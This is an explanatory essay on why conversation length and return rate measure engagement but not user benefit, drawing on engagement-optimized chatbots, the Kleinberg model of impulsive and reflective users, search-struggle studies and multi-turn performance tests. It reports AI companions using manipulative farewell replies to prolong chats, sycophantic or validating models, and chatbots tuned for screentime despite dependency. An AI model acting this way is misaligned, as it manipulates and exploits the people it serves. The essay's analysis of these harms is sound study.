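# Why conversation length and return rates cannot by themselves distinguish engagement from user benefit

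## What do conversation length and return rate measure, and what are they taken to show?

Conversation length and return rate are two common measures of how people use chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Conversation length is how much a person and the assistant say to each other in one session. Return rate is the share of users who come back. Companies like these measures largely because they can calculate them from server logs without asking users anything. Developers use them to choose between versions of a product, and investors use them to compare firms. It is easy to treat heavy use as evidence that a product is good for people.

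Suppose two people each spend forty minutes with an assistant, trying to appeal against a refused insurance claim. The first gets a usable letter, sends it, and returns the next day to ask about something else. The second gets a letter that cites a clause his policy does not contain, spends most of the forty minutes trying to have it corrected, gives up, and returns the next day to try again. The company's log records a 40-minute conversation and a next-day return for both, so anyone with only those two figures would have to score the conversations alike.

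### Counting turns, minutes and returns

Conversation length is the number of turns, minutes or words in one conversation. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A session is a stretch of use that ends after a set period of inactivity, often 30 minutes. Return rate is the share of users who use the assistant again within a set period, such as a day, week or month.

A conversation's length in turns can differ greatly from its length in minutes. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract and then reads it for twenty minutes has had a one-turn, twenty-minute conversation, while someone trading jokes can get through twenty turns in five minutes. Measured length also depends on the inactivity cut-off. Suppose a person chats from 12:00 to 12:10, goes to lunch, and chats again from 12:50 to 1:00. With a 30-minute cut-off, the log shows two ten-minute sessions. With a 60-minute cut-off,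 it shows a single one-hour session that includes the 40-minute lunch break.

Researchers usually have to adjust usage logs. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot named Ash, counts active days, sessions, user messages and session minutes separately. It caps each session at 120 minutes because people leave the app open when they are not using it. It also takes logarithms of all the counts except active days, since most people have low counts and a few have very high ones.

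This skew can make the mean length misleading. If ninety-nine conversations run to ten messages and one runs to 5,000, the mean is about 60, which is far from the length of any of them. Real data can be similarly skewed. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) counted 531,044 conversations from a single day in October 2022 on the app of Chai Research, where people chat with AI characters. Half had ten messages or fewer (counting both sides), 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The number of conversations of length *n* fell off roughly as *n* to the power −1.8. Irvine and colleagues point out that such a distribution has an undefined variance, which makes the sample mean unreliable. A tail this heavy also has no finite mean, so the average doesn't settle as data accumulate and jumps whenever a longer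 chat is added.

To fix this, they averaged only the conversations of at most 100 messages. This makes the average stable, but a chat that grows from 90 messages to 110 drops out of it. The same data had a spike at exactly 70 messages, because Chai limited non-paying users to 70 a day and some of them used the whole allowance in one conversation.

Return rates also depend on how they are defined. Irvine and colleagues define "day X retention" as the fraction of users who chat on the Xth day after their first conversation. A person who starts on a Sunday and comes back every Sunday counts as absent on day 30, which is a Tuesday, though a monthly rule would count the same person as active. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie and its domestic version Xingye, counts as a monthly active user any device that performs at least one action in its apps during the month, or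 any account that logs in on the web. It warns that one person may be counted more than once. In *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025), the venture capital firm a16z reports month-12 retention of 68% for ChatGPT's paying users and 57% for Gemini's. These figures are not meaningfully comparable with a day-30 figure from a free app.

### Engagement, benefit and the validity of a proxy

Even careful counting would not distinguish the two insurance cases. Engagement is how much and how often people use the assistant, whatever the reason. User benefit is how much better off a person is because of that use, judged by goals the person would endorse on reflection. Only gains caused by the use count, so if the first user could have found a good template letter elsewhere in five minutes, the forty minutes did her less good than it seems. Engagement and benefit differ most in dependence, which is repeated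 use that the person would not endorse on reflection and that continues out of habit, craving or because the person can no longer do without it.

Logs record engagement but not benefit, so companies use a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for something hard to observe. Whether a proxy is sound depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it captures what people say it measures and not something else. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), which develops a questionnaire about people's relationships with AI companions, traces this idea to a 1955 psychology paper by Cronbach and Meehl and describes two checks: whether a measure correlates with other variables that theory links to it (convergent validity), and whether it predicts the outcomes it should (predictive validity).

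Both checks test whether the measure changes when its target changes. A good measure must also have what psychologists call discriminant validity, meaning it doesn't change in response to other causes. A thermometer that rises with the temperature but also rises when someone shakes it lacks discriminant validity.

The Ash study applied the first test. For each pairing of an engagement count with an outcome, such as life satisfaction or sleep quality, it examined whether people who used the app more over four weeks improved more by week 4. This is the right thing to check, and most companies publish less. But an association would not by itself show that using the app caused the improvement, since people who are already getting better may also have more energy to talk to it.

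When Irvine and colleagues artificially delayed every reply on Chai by one second, mean conversation length fell by about 3%, and with a two-second delay it fell by about 6%. Conversation length thus depends on server speed, and the spike at 70 messages shows that it also depends on pricing. A company can correct for both, because it knows how fast its servers are and what its limits are. It cannot as easily correct for a hard task, a model that keeps failing, or an absorbed user, because all three can produce the same number of turns.

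A 40-minute chat is evidence of benefit only to the extent that people who were helped have such chats more often than people who were not. If the two groups have them equally often, the length of a chat is no evidence of whether it helped. The same is true of a return the next day.

### From more turns to "less time"

Long conversations became a goal most openly in social chatbots, which people use mainly for company. Microsoft launched one called XiaoIce in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring the success of such systems by the average number of conversation-turns per session, where more is better, alongside the number of active users. XiaoIce went from 5 turns per session in its first version to 23 by 2016. Digital personal assistants had 1 to 3, and conversations between humans averaged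 9 in the team's user study. An assistant that sets an alarm in one turn therefore scores poorly on this metric, as does a conversation between friends.

Zhou and colleagues knew the metric had problems. They note that a bot can stretch a conversation with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" They also say that adding task skills tends to reduce turns per session in the short term, because the skills get the user's task done faster. In other words, the success metric goes down when the bot becomes more useful. Their answer was to average over one to six months, on the theory that bland bots drive people away and useful ones build trust. (The more usual convention, according to *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), is to treat turns per session as a short-term signal and sessions per user as the long-term one.)

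The usage figures are compatible with that theory. Turns per session stayed at 23 from 2016 to 2018 while Microsoft added task skills and active users rose from 150 million to 660 million. But Microsoft also introduced voice calls and new language models and expanded to new countries in those years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the skills. Averaging turns per session over a longer period also only makes it a better measure of engagement, without showing whether that engagement benefits users.

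The longest XiaoIce conversation on record lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, over 7,151 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), which shares two authors with the XiaoIce design paper, presents the high average conversation length and the very long sessions as demonstrating the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. In the design paper, Zhou and colleagues report the same conversation, but they also say they set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect the user's health, and they worry that users might become addicted. I find it hard to see how the number alone could support one reading over the other.

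In Chai's 2023 work, Irvine and colleagues openly assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and be more likely to return. They tested ways to increase both using A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do. The chatbot drafted four replies, a second model (the "reward model") scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. One 30-day test on new users compared three versions of the reward model, each predicting something different. The table shows the changes relative to having no reward model.

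| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, and the gap is well outside the margins of error of about 4.5 points. So length and return rate can rank the same products differently even when they are used only to measure engagement.

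Social chatbot companies now tend to report usage time, user numbers and revenue. On its timeline, Chai AI lists a 2023 model that it optimized to make a chat session less likely to end, and a December 2025 upgrade that raised "screentime" and revenue by 25%. In a July press release, Chai AI (2026) puts its yearly revenue above $100 million and describes human benefit as central to its work, but gives no measure of that benefit. MiniMax reported an average of 20 million monthly active users for Talkie and Xingye together in the first nine months of 2025. *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children* (Cuthbertson, 2026) gives an outside estimate of about 11 million for Talkie alone in October 2026, before Apple removed the app from its store.

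How people interpret such figures depends a good deal on what they already think of the product. The head of Character.AI, another companion app, puts average use at 80 minutes a day, and The Decoder's headline, *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, clearly presents this as a problem. The app-tracking firm Apptopia found that among the tenth of Claude users who spent the most time on it, daily use rose from 39 minutes in June 2025 to 186 in December. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots January 2026* (2026) says three hours a day probably means "workflow integration". Both interpretations may well be right, but usage time alone does not establish either.

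OpenAI has publicly given up on time as a measure of success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. This departs from counting turns, but the statement includes no figure for how often users do what they came for. Microsoft's rate of successful sessions is one attempt at such a figure.

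OpenAI recognized that time spent can have different causes, but it did not apply the same reasoning to return visits. It says it watches whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Yet the man with the faulty insurance letter also came back. In the same statement, OpenAI mentions an over-agreeable update that it withdrew (the GPT-4o update of April 2025) and admits that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of emotional dependency, even though dependent users are among the most likely to return.

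Product teams also still use engagement as a target. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (September 2026), a paper on a conversational assistant, describes randomized online experiments as the standard for deciding whether a change improves user engagement, and explores less resource-intensive ways to predict their results.

OpenAI also presents rising use of ChatGPT as a picture of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reports that, six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI has since extended the underlying data to September 2026 in *Signals individual data* (2026).

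The June count calls for some caution. OpenAI drew a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026, and followed them to the end of May, so only accounts from the first six or seven weeks of that window could have reached the six-month mark. The number of kinds of task is cumulative, so it can never fall. OpenAI excluded people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, but does not explain in its method note how it treated people who quit later. If they drop out of the average, some of the 50% rise could come from light users leaving. Even if the whole rise is real, it is a rise in messages, and a person who now needs three attempts to get a usable answer also sends more messages.

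## How can conversations of equal length leave users better off or worse off?

The two people with the insurance claim spent equally long with the assistant, but only one was better off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that the same thing can happen with averages over millions of users. Their mathematical model describes people scrolling through posts or videos, but most of it applies to chat if each step is treated as one turn. They assume that the company wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behavior, so the problem can arise even when the company isn't greedy.

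### A user with two sides

In the model, each user has a reflective side, which considers whether the session is worth the time, and an impulsive side, which reacts only to the latest item. If the impulsive side likes that item, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective side can object. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host won't refill it. They treat the reflective side's wishes as what the person really wants, which fits the definition of user benefit used here.

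The model needs four quantities:

- *q* is the chance, after each useful step, that there is more of value to come.
- *p* is the chance, after each step, that the impulsive side carries on.
- *W* is the cost of a step's time, meaning what the person could have gained by doing something else.
- *v* is the average net value of a useful step, after subtracting the cost of its time, in units of *W*.

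(The paper uses the value before subtracting the cost of time. A *v* of 1 here corresponds to a value of 2*W* there.)

A session has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something out of it. There is always one useful step, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1/(1−*q*) steps. Then the reflective side is done. If the impulsive side isn't, a second phase begins, in which each step costs *W* and brings nothing. There is one such step with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, for an average of *p*/(1−*p*). Adding the phases gives:

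Expected length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

Expected benefit = *vW*/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

These match the paper's equations, except that Kleinberg and colleagues replace a negative expected benefit with zero, because the users in their model foresee how a visit will go and stay away if it isn't worth it.

### Two products with ten-step sessions

If *v* and *W* are both 1, a useful step leaves the user 1 better off and a useless one leaves them 1 worse off. Product A, with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0, averages ten steps per session, all useful, for an average benefit of +10. Product B, with *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 8/9, also averages ten steps per session, but on average two are useful and eight are useless, so the average benefit is 2 − 8 = −6.

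A user with perfect foresight would never open Product B. Its users must misjudge it, perhaps because they remember the two good steps and forget the other eight. But the products can differ in benefit even without such misjudgment. If each useful step in Product B had a net value of 5 instead of 1, the total benefit would be 10 − 8 = +2, and even a user with perfect foresight would visit. The company would still see ten steps for both products, but users of Product A would gain five times as much.

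Collecting more data on length would only give the company a more precise estimate of the 10-step average that both products share. The full distribution of lengths is a little more informative, since 10% of sessions in Product A end after one step, compared with about 5.6% in Product B. However, this doesn't help much, because swapping *p* and *q* in either product would leave its distribution exactly the same but make its benefit very different.

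| | *q* | *p* | Average length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Product A, swapped | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | −8 |
| Product B | 0.5 | 8/9 | 10 | −6 |
| Product B, swapped | 8/9 | 0.5 | 10 | +8 |

The swap works because a session's length is the sum of a useful stretch and a useless one, and the sum is the same whichever of the two is long. Even with the lengths of a billion Product B sessions, a company could not rule out that it was running the swapped version, in which users do well. The formula for length also doesn't include *v*, the net value of each useful step. If *v* fell by nine-tenths, sessions would be just as long, provided people still came.

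### When length does track benefit

If *p* is zero, there is no second phase. Length is then 1/(1−*q*) and benefit is *vW*/(1−*q*), or *vW* times the length. For a given *v* and *W*, doubling the length of sessions therefore doubles the benefit. Companies implicitly assume this case when they treat longer use as better use.

Suppose a company starts with Product A and gradually makes it more "moreish", the paper's word for a high *p*. Average length rises from 10 towards 20, and every test along the way looks like a success. But the benefit to users falls from +10 to zero at *p* = 10/11. Beyond that point, foresighted users quit altogether, so the company suddenly loses them just after recording its longest sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this setup the version with the longest sessions always gives users no net benefit.

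A higher *p* can benefit users, since what appeals to the impulsive side may also be worth more to the reflective side. Suppose each useful step in Product A gains 0.4 in value as *p* goes from 0 to 1. Then moving from *p* = 0 to *p* = 0.5 raises both length and benefit from 10 to 11. Beyond that point, length keeps rising but benefit falls, reaching about zero at *p* = 0.93, when sessions last about 24 steps. If a company had found early on that length and benefit rose together, its finding would have been correct at the time but would not hold at these higher values of *p*.

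Even if users have no impulsive side, session length can be a misleading measure of benefit when *v* varies. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A product with *q* = 0.95 and *v* = 0.25 has 20-step sessions with a benefit of 5, twice the length of Product A's sessions and half the benefit. They also prove that when the version of a product with the longest sessions is not the most beneficial, it has either a higher *p* than the most beneficial version, or a higher *q* and a lower *v*.

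A company that relies on length therefore has to assume that *p* is low in every version it might choose, and that a useful step is worth about the same in each. These assumptions needn't hold exactly. Suppose *p* never exceeds 0.1, the value of a useful step before accounting for the user's time stays within 0.1 of 2, and the best version has ten-step sessions. By the paper's formula, if the company chooses the version with the longest sessions, users lose at most about 2.2 out of a benefit of around 10. If *p* can be as high as 8/9, the limit on the loss rises to about 19, which is too high to be reassuring. The company cannot tell from session lengths which case applies.

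*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a shopping assistant whose developers used engagement, defined as the number of rounds in a session, as the success metric. In an A/B test, a version that asked more questions before recommending anything had longer conversations. The share of conversations that led to a purchase rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The extra questions may have helped shoppers in ways that purchases don't measure, but the result would look the same if the assistant had only spread the same help over more turns.

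### Eight failed attempts

The model doesn't account for the number of turns it can take to reach a useful answer, which matters a great deal in chat. A video is either worth watching or not, but a useful conversation can run long because the task is hard or because the assistant keeps getting it wrong.

Product C is a hypothetical assistant whose ten-turn conversations consist of eight failed attempts and two useful turns. If every turn takes time worth 1 to the user, a useful turn provides 2, and a failed attempt provides nothing, then each useful turn adds 1 to the net benefit and each failure subtracts 1. The total is 2 − 8 = −6. Product C thus matches Product B in both length and benefit, but its users need not have an impulsive side. Trying again makes sense whenever the user thinks the next attempt has a better than even chance of working. A user who keeps overestimating that chance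 can reach the eighth failure through decisions that each seemed sensible.

The user may even end up better off. If the two useful turns get a large claim paid, and so are worth 10 each before subtracting the time spent, the benefit is 20 − 10 = +10, the same as in Product A, even though the assistant wasted eight turns. So a poor assistant can leave people better off when the stakes are high, and a company that measured only benefit would not notice how much better the assistant could have done.

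In tests of current systems, extra turns sometimes help the user and sometimes add little. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) evaluated assistants that help decision-makers with optimization problems, and found that conversations led to better solutions than one-shot answers. The extra rounds helped because the decision-makers often didn't know quite what they wanted until a proposed solution showed them the trade-offs. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), models helped a simulated shopper choose products. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly. Some models also kept repeating the same features of an item when the shopper asked for more detail. No model worked out more than 54% of the shopper's preferences, despite using all the turns available.

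The model also simplifies how time affects use. *W* doesn't appear in the formula for length, so a more time-consuming step can keep people from starting a session but cannot shorten one they have started. But longer waits seem to shorten chats. *Worth the Wait* (2026) studied visitors to compar:IA, a site for comparing chatbots. When answers took 2.7 times as long as usual, visitors were 3.7 percentage points less likely to continue after the second to sixth turn, from an average of 51.2%. (An estimate based only on delays from provider congestion, which comes closer to isolating cause and effect, was smaller and too imprecise to rule out zero.) The drop fits with the delay experiment on Chai.

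### Finding out what the reflective side wanted

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to learn whether sessions benefit users, which session length alone doesn't show. The most direct is to ask people after a session whether it was worth their time, and to compare the answers across sessions of different lengths. A one-step session has a benefit of +1 in both Product B and its swapped version, but a ten-step session averages about −5.5 in Product B and about +7.5 in the swapped version. A modest number of honest answers about long sessions would therefore distinguish the two versions, which even a billion session lengths could not do.

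A company could also ask how long people had wanted to stay. Users of Product A would say ten turns, and users of Product B would say two. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimizing the time people spend beyond what they wanted, since people who never use a product spend none, but they think measuring that time is useful for estimating *p*.

Their other suggestions involve design. In the model, a suggested break gives the reflective side a chance to take over. People who are still benefiting from the session will mostly continue, while those who stayed on impulse will tend to leave, so many departures right after breaks are a sign of a high *p*. Autoplay has the opposite effect. If it lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip far more than sessions of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. OpenAI's break reminders could also serve as a test of this kind.

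A chat company could distinguish the three products by using both a break and a question about how much time users had wanted to spend. Many users of Product B would leave at the break, but most users of Product C would stay because they still need their answer, so a company that used only the break would confuse Product C with Product A. Users of Products B and C would both say they had wanted a two-turn conversation, so the question alone would not separate those two.

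Kleinberg and colleagues also recommend looking at how many people use the product at all, since longer sessions among fewer users suggest a high *p*. (Models that infer usefulness from return visits build on a similar idea.)

Unlike users of a video feed, people in a chat sometimes say goodbye, which roughly marks the point where their reflective side is done with the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion gave one of six randomly assigned replies. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages when it replied with a plain goodbye and 3.60 when it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. This is much like the model's second phase.

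The model doesn't match the experiment perfectly because it doesn't account for politeness. Among a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 43% did so at least partly out of politeness. The experiment also told people when to say goodbye, whereas in the real-world logs that De Freitas and colleagues checked, only 12% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23% on the older chatbot Cleverbot contained a farewell.

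### Later work on the two-sided user

*The Inversion Problem*, a follow-up essay by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), states, "More data alone is not a solution." It recommends comparing behaviors that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. When users click on articles but don't finish them, impulse is probably driving the clicks. The essay also suggests surveying a small sample of users about their considered preferences and using the answers to interpret everyone else's behavior.

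According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioral data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. Product B is an extreme case, because the reflective side didn't want eight of every ten steps in the log.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which items people choose instead of how long they stay. In their model, each item has some "enrichment", its real value to the user, and some "temptation", its immediate pull. They estimate the two by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards, assuming that ratings give more weight to enrichment than choices do. That assumption seems reasonable for films but is less obvious for a chatbot that flatters its users, who may well rate it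 highly for the flattery. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, recommends asking users later and judging assistants by delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward goals.

Anwar and colleagues also consider what the user would otherwise be doing. If the alternative is aimless scrolling, a platform should try to keep the user while offering something better. If the alternative is studying for an exam, the platform may do best to recommend nothing. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, *W* represents the value of the alternative, so the same ten-step session can leave a user better off on a dull train ride and worse off the night before an exam.

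*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) applies the model of a user with reflective and impulsive sides to chatbots. A long conversation suits a student who is learning but not an engineer who wants a quick answer, and a therapy chatbot that keeps validating its user may prolong the conversation while delaying progress. In this version of the model, the reflective side decides whether to engage, and the impulsive side decides for how long. The reflective side can also refuse tempting content to teach the algorithm what the user really wants.

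Refusing a tempting reply leaves the user worse off now and benefits them only later, so it takes foresight. Suppose the tempting reply is worth 8 to the user, a better one is worth 10, and the tempting one holds the user's attention for twice as long. When other users' tastes dominate what the algorithm offers, Shirali's formula implies that refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks more than five interactions ahead. A button for signaling disinterest would lower that threshold to 3.2 interactions if each click subtracted a small amount, 0.4, from the value the user gets. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of reply is worth to them, which someone new to a chatbot may well not know.

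Extra engagement can fail to benefit people even if they aren't impulsive. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who talks to an emotional support chatbot only when the chance that they need support seems high enough. The chatbot always tells users who are in a bad state that they are, but it sometimes tells users who are fine the same thing. If 30% of users are in a bad state and people engage only when they put the chance at 60% or more, the chatbot's messages raise the share of users who engage from zero to half, but the user's expected payoff stays at 0.42.

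## Does a long conversation mean a hard task, a failing model or an absorbed user?

The ten-step sessions of Products A, B and C were hypothetical, but search engines have the same problem in practice. Someone who types five queries about Portugal may be happily planning a holiday or unable to find a ferry timetable. *Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the number of queries can distinguish the two cases.

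### Struggling and exploring in web search

Researchers picked out long sessions on a single subject (those with at least three different queries) from four weeks of logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Crowd workers examined every query, click and timestamp in 3,000 of these sessions and judged what the searcher was doing. They labeled 40% as exploring (looking into several sides of an open-ended topic), 36% as struggling (having trouble finding something) and 23% as exploring with some struggle. They could not judge the remaining 1%.

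Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 distinct queries and struggling sessions 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the judges thought that more than three-quarters of the exploring sessions had succeeded, compared with fewer than half of the struggling ones.

This result applies only to long sessions. Hassan and colleagues left out sessions with one or two queries, which are too short to show either pattern, so the number of queries may still be informative across all sessions. Among long sessions, though, the exact length does little to show which pattern a session follows.

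The wording of the queries was more useful for telling struggling users from exploring ones. Struggling users stayed close to their first query. One asked in several slightly different ways whether tax software bought one year would still work the next. Exploring users moved away from their first query, adding and dropping terms, and clicked on more results per query later in the session. They also tended to stay longer on the pages they opened, so counting minutes might separate the two groups a little better than counting queries.

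A statistical model using all these signals classified 82% of sessions correctly, compared with 64% for always guessing "exploring". It got 74% right from the first query alone, before there was any session length to measure, using the query's topic and how earlier searchers had fared with it. But the labels were uncertain. The judges had to guess at other people's experience, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.59 on the type of session and 0.62 on whether it succeeded.

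People who struggle with a search often seem to succeed in the end. In *Struggling and Success in Web Search*, Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) collected nearly 7.5 million Bing tasks in which the first two queries led to no clicks, or only to pages that the person left within ten seconds. About 40% of these tasks ended in apparent success, defined as a final click followed by at least 30 seconds without further activity. This measure is rough, since it also counts someone who clicks on a useless page and then gives up. Judges compared pairs of tasks, one from each group. When most of them agreed, they judged the apparently successful task to be the more successful one 68% of the time and chose the other task 25% of the time.

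Length gave some indication of the outcome of these struggling tasks. Successful tasks were slightly shorter, and people were more likely to continue an unsuccessful one. The more queries they had made, the more likely they were to try another. But in a sample of successful tasks, judges placed the turning point at the last query 62% of the time, and until then, a search that was about to succeed could look much like one that was about to fail.

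### Hard tasks and extra requests

A hard task can require a long conversation even if the assistant makes no mistakes. A person doing their taxes after moving between two countries has to supply dates, incomes and details of where they lived, and may not know which of these matter until the assistant asks.

People also lengthen conversations by asking for more things. WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations by type. The paper's figures imply that these conversations had an average of 3.7 user messages. About 55% of the follow-up messages were new requests, 43% were further attempts to get the same thing, and just under 2% were positive feedback.

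A ten-turn conversation could therefore be ten easy requests or one request made ten times. Even telling new requests from retries doesn't quite separate good conversations from bad ones. If someone types "hi" and then asks for a poem, the poem counts as a new request. Most retries included some feedback, and a person who asks for a warmer tone may only have realized they wanted it after seeing the first draft.

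Researchers use the term "repair turn" for a turn that a user spends fixing a misunderstanding or asking again. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) looks for two kinds in real chats: repeated fragmentary prompts and clarifications after an apparent misunderstanding. It found that how often people ran into difficulty varied with what they were trying to do, and that longer answers were not consistently harder to deal with than short ones. So a repair turn can be a sign of difficult material as well as a bad answer.

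Hard tasks also make failure more likely, so these two causes of long conversations often occur together. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, asked college students to submit their ChatGPT conversations and describe what they had wanted and how the conversations went. They analyzed 194 conversations from 25 students, and counted one as a failure only if the student's comment or rating indicated that the goal was not met. Multi-turn conversations failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single-turn ones.

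Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long exchange is a sign of difficulty rather than engagement. The averages reasonably support this, but 70% of the multi-turn conversations did not fail. The students also chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on. The two rates don't show whether the extra turns came from hard tasks or from poor answers to easy ones, since either could lead a student to send more messages.

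AI agents make conversation length even harder to interpret because they carry out many steps on their own between messages. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move a company's records to a new database and then goes to bed. If the agent works for six hours, the conversation has only one turn, the same as a request for a synonym, but its duration suggests extreme engagement even though the user slept through nearly all of it. Under the 30-minute inactivity rule, the session ends while the agent is still working if only the user's actions count as activity, but lasts all night if the agent's actions count too. The six hours may reflect a large job, a slow machine or an agent repeating steps without making progress.

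### How models get lost

Researchers can tell a failing model from a hard task by keeping the task fixed and changing only how the user presents it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using another language model to play the user. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. They gave each model an instruction either in full or in pieces, with at most one new piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

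Splitting the instructions across messages lowered scores by 39% on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 out of 100 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

One of the arithmetic problems shows how this can happen. A boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then will divide 60 by 20 and get three hours. After the user mentions the melting, the model may try to patch its answer by adding the 1.2 hours it takes to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in three hours, for a total of 4.2. But snowballs also melt during the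 extra time. The boy gains only 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours.

This patched answer is an illustration, but Laban and colleagues found the same pattern in their transcripts. Models proposed full solutions before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their earlier attempts. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later treat as things the user had said.

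The simulated user doesn't complain about a wrong answer. The conversation ends when the model gets the answer right or the user has no more pieces to reveal. A real person who noticed that 4.2 hours was wrong would probably write back, and each attempt to fix the answer would add a turn. The experiment shows why these extra turns become necessary, but it doesn't measure how many of them real users send.

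It does show that repeating the user's instructions helps. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it got the full instruction at the start and 59.1 when the instruction was split across messages. Adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised the lower score to 76.6. This extra turn made the conversation both longer and more useful, although a better assistant would not have needed it.

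Models also became much less consistent. The score a model reached in its best tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. Two people could therefore bring the same task to the same assistant and, by chance alone, one could finish on schedule while the other had to correct it repeatedly.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers split 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. Both models became unreliable with just two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. This makes the number of turns hard to use as a measure of failure, because most of the decline had already appeared in the shortest multi-turn conversations.

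Models could do better or worse in real conversations than in these simulations. The simulated users always provided everything the model needed and stayed on topic, which real users often don't. But many real requests lack only a minor detail, whereas the main experiment broke every instruction into as many pieces as possible.

Newer models still have the problem, though to very different degrees. Laban's team repeated the test on later models and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested. The losses were fairly large for every model on database queries but varied a lot between models on code and math.

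Some of this is fixable. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% on split math problems, and special training then recovered between 75% and 100% of the gap. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. A company therefore can't assume that a given number of turns reflects the same amount of failure in two models, or perhaps even in two versions of the same model.

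Scores also fall in tests with genuine follow-up questions, but these results are harder to interpret. On the patient questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, but the follow-up is a different question and may be harder. *ToolTurns* (2026), a November test of models that use software tools, reports a smaller drop for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Part of that drop may come from the grading, because the AI judge had no access to the tool results from earlier requests and could not always identify the source of information a model reused.

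### Absorbed users

Some people have long sessions because they are enjoying themselves. *Improving searcher struggle detection via the reversal theory* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Pinterest user who searched for "guy proposing ideas", went through more than 900 results and saved 27 of them. In a short survey, this person reported enjoying the whole session. Another user also put in a lot of effort but was struggling, making over twenty searches for "curly hair dye" without finding anything satisfactory.

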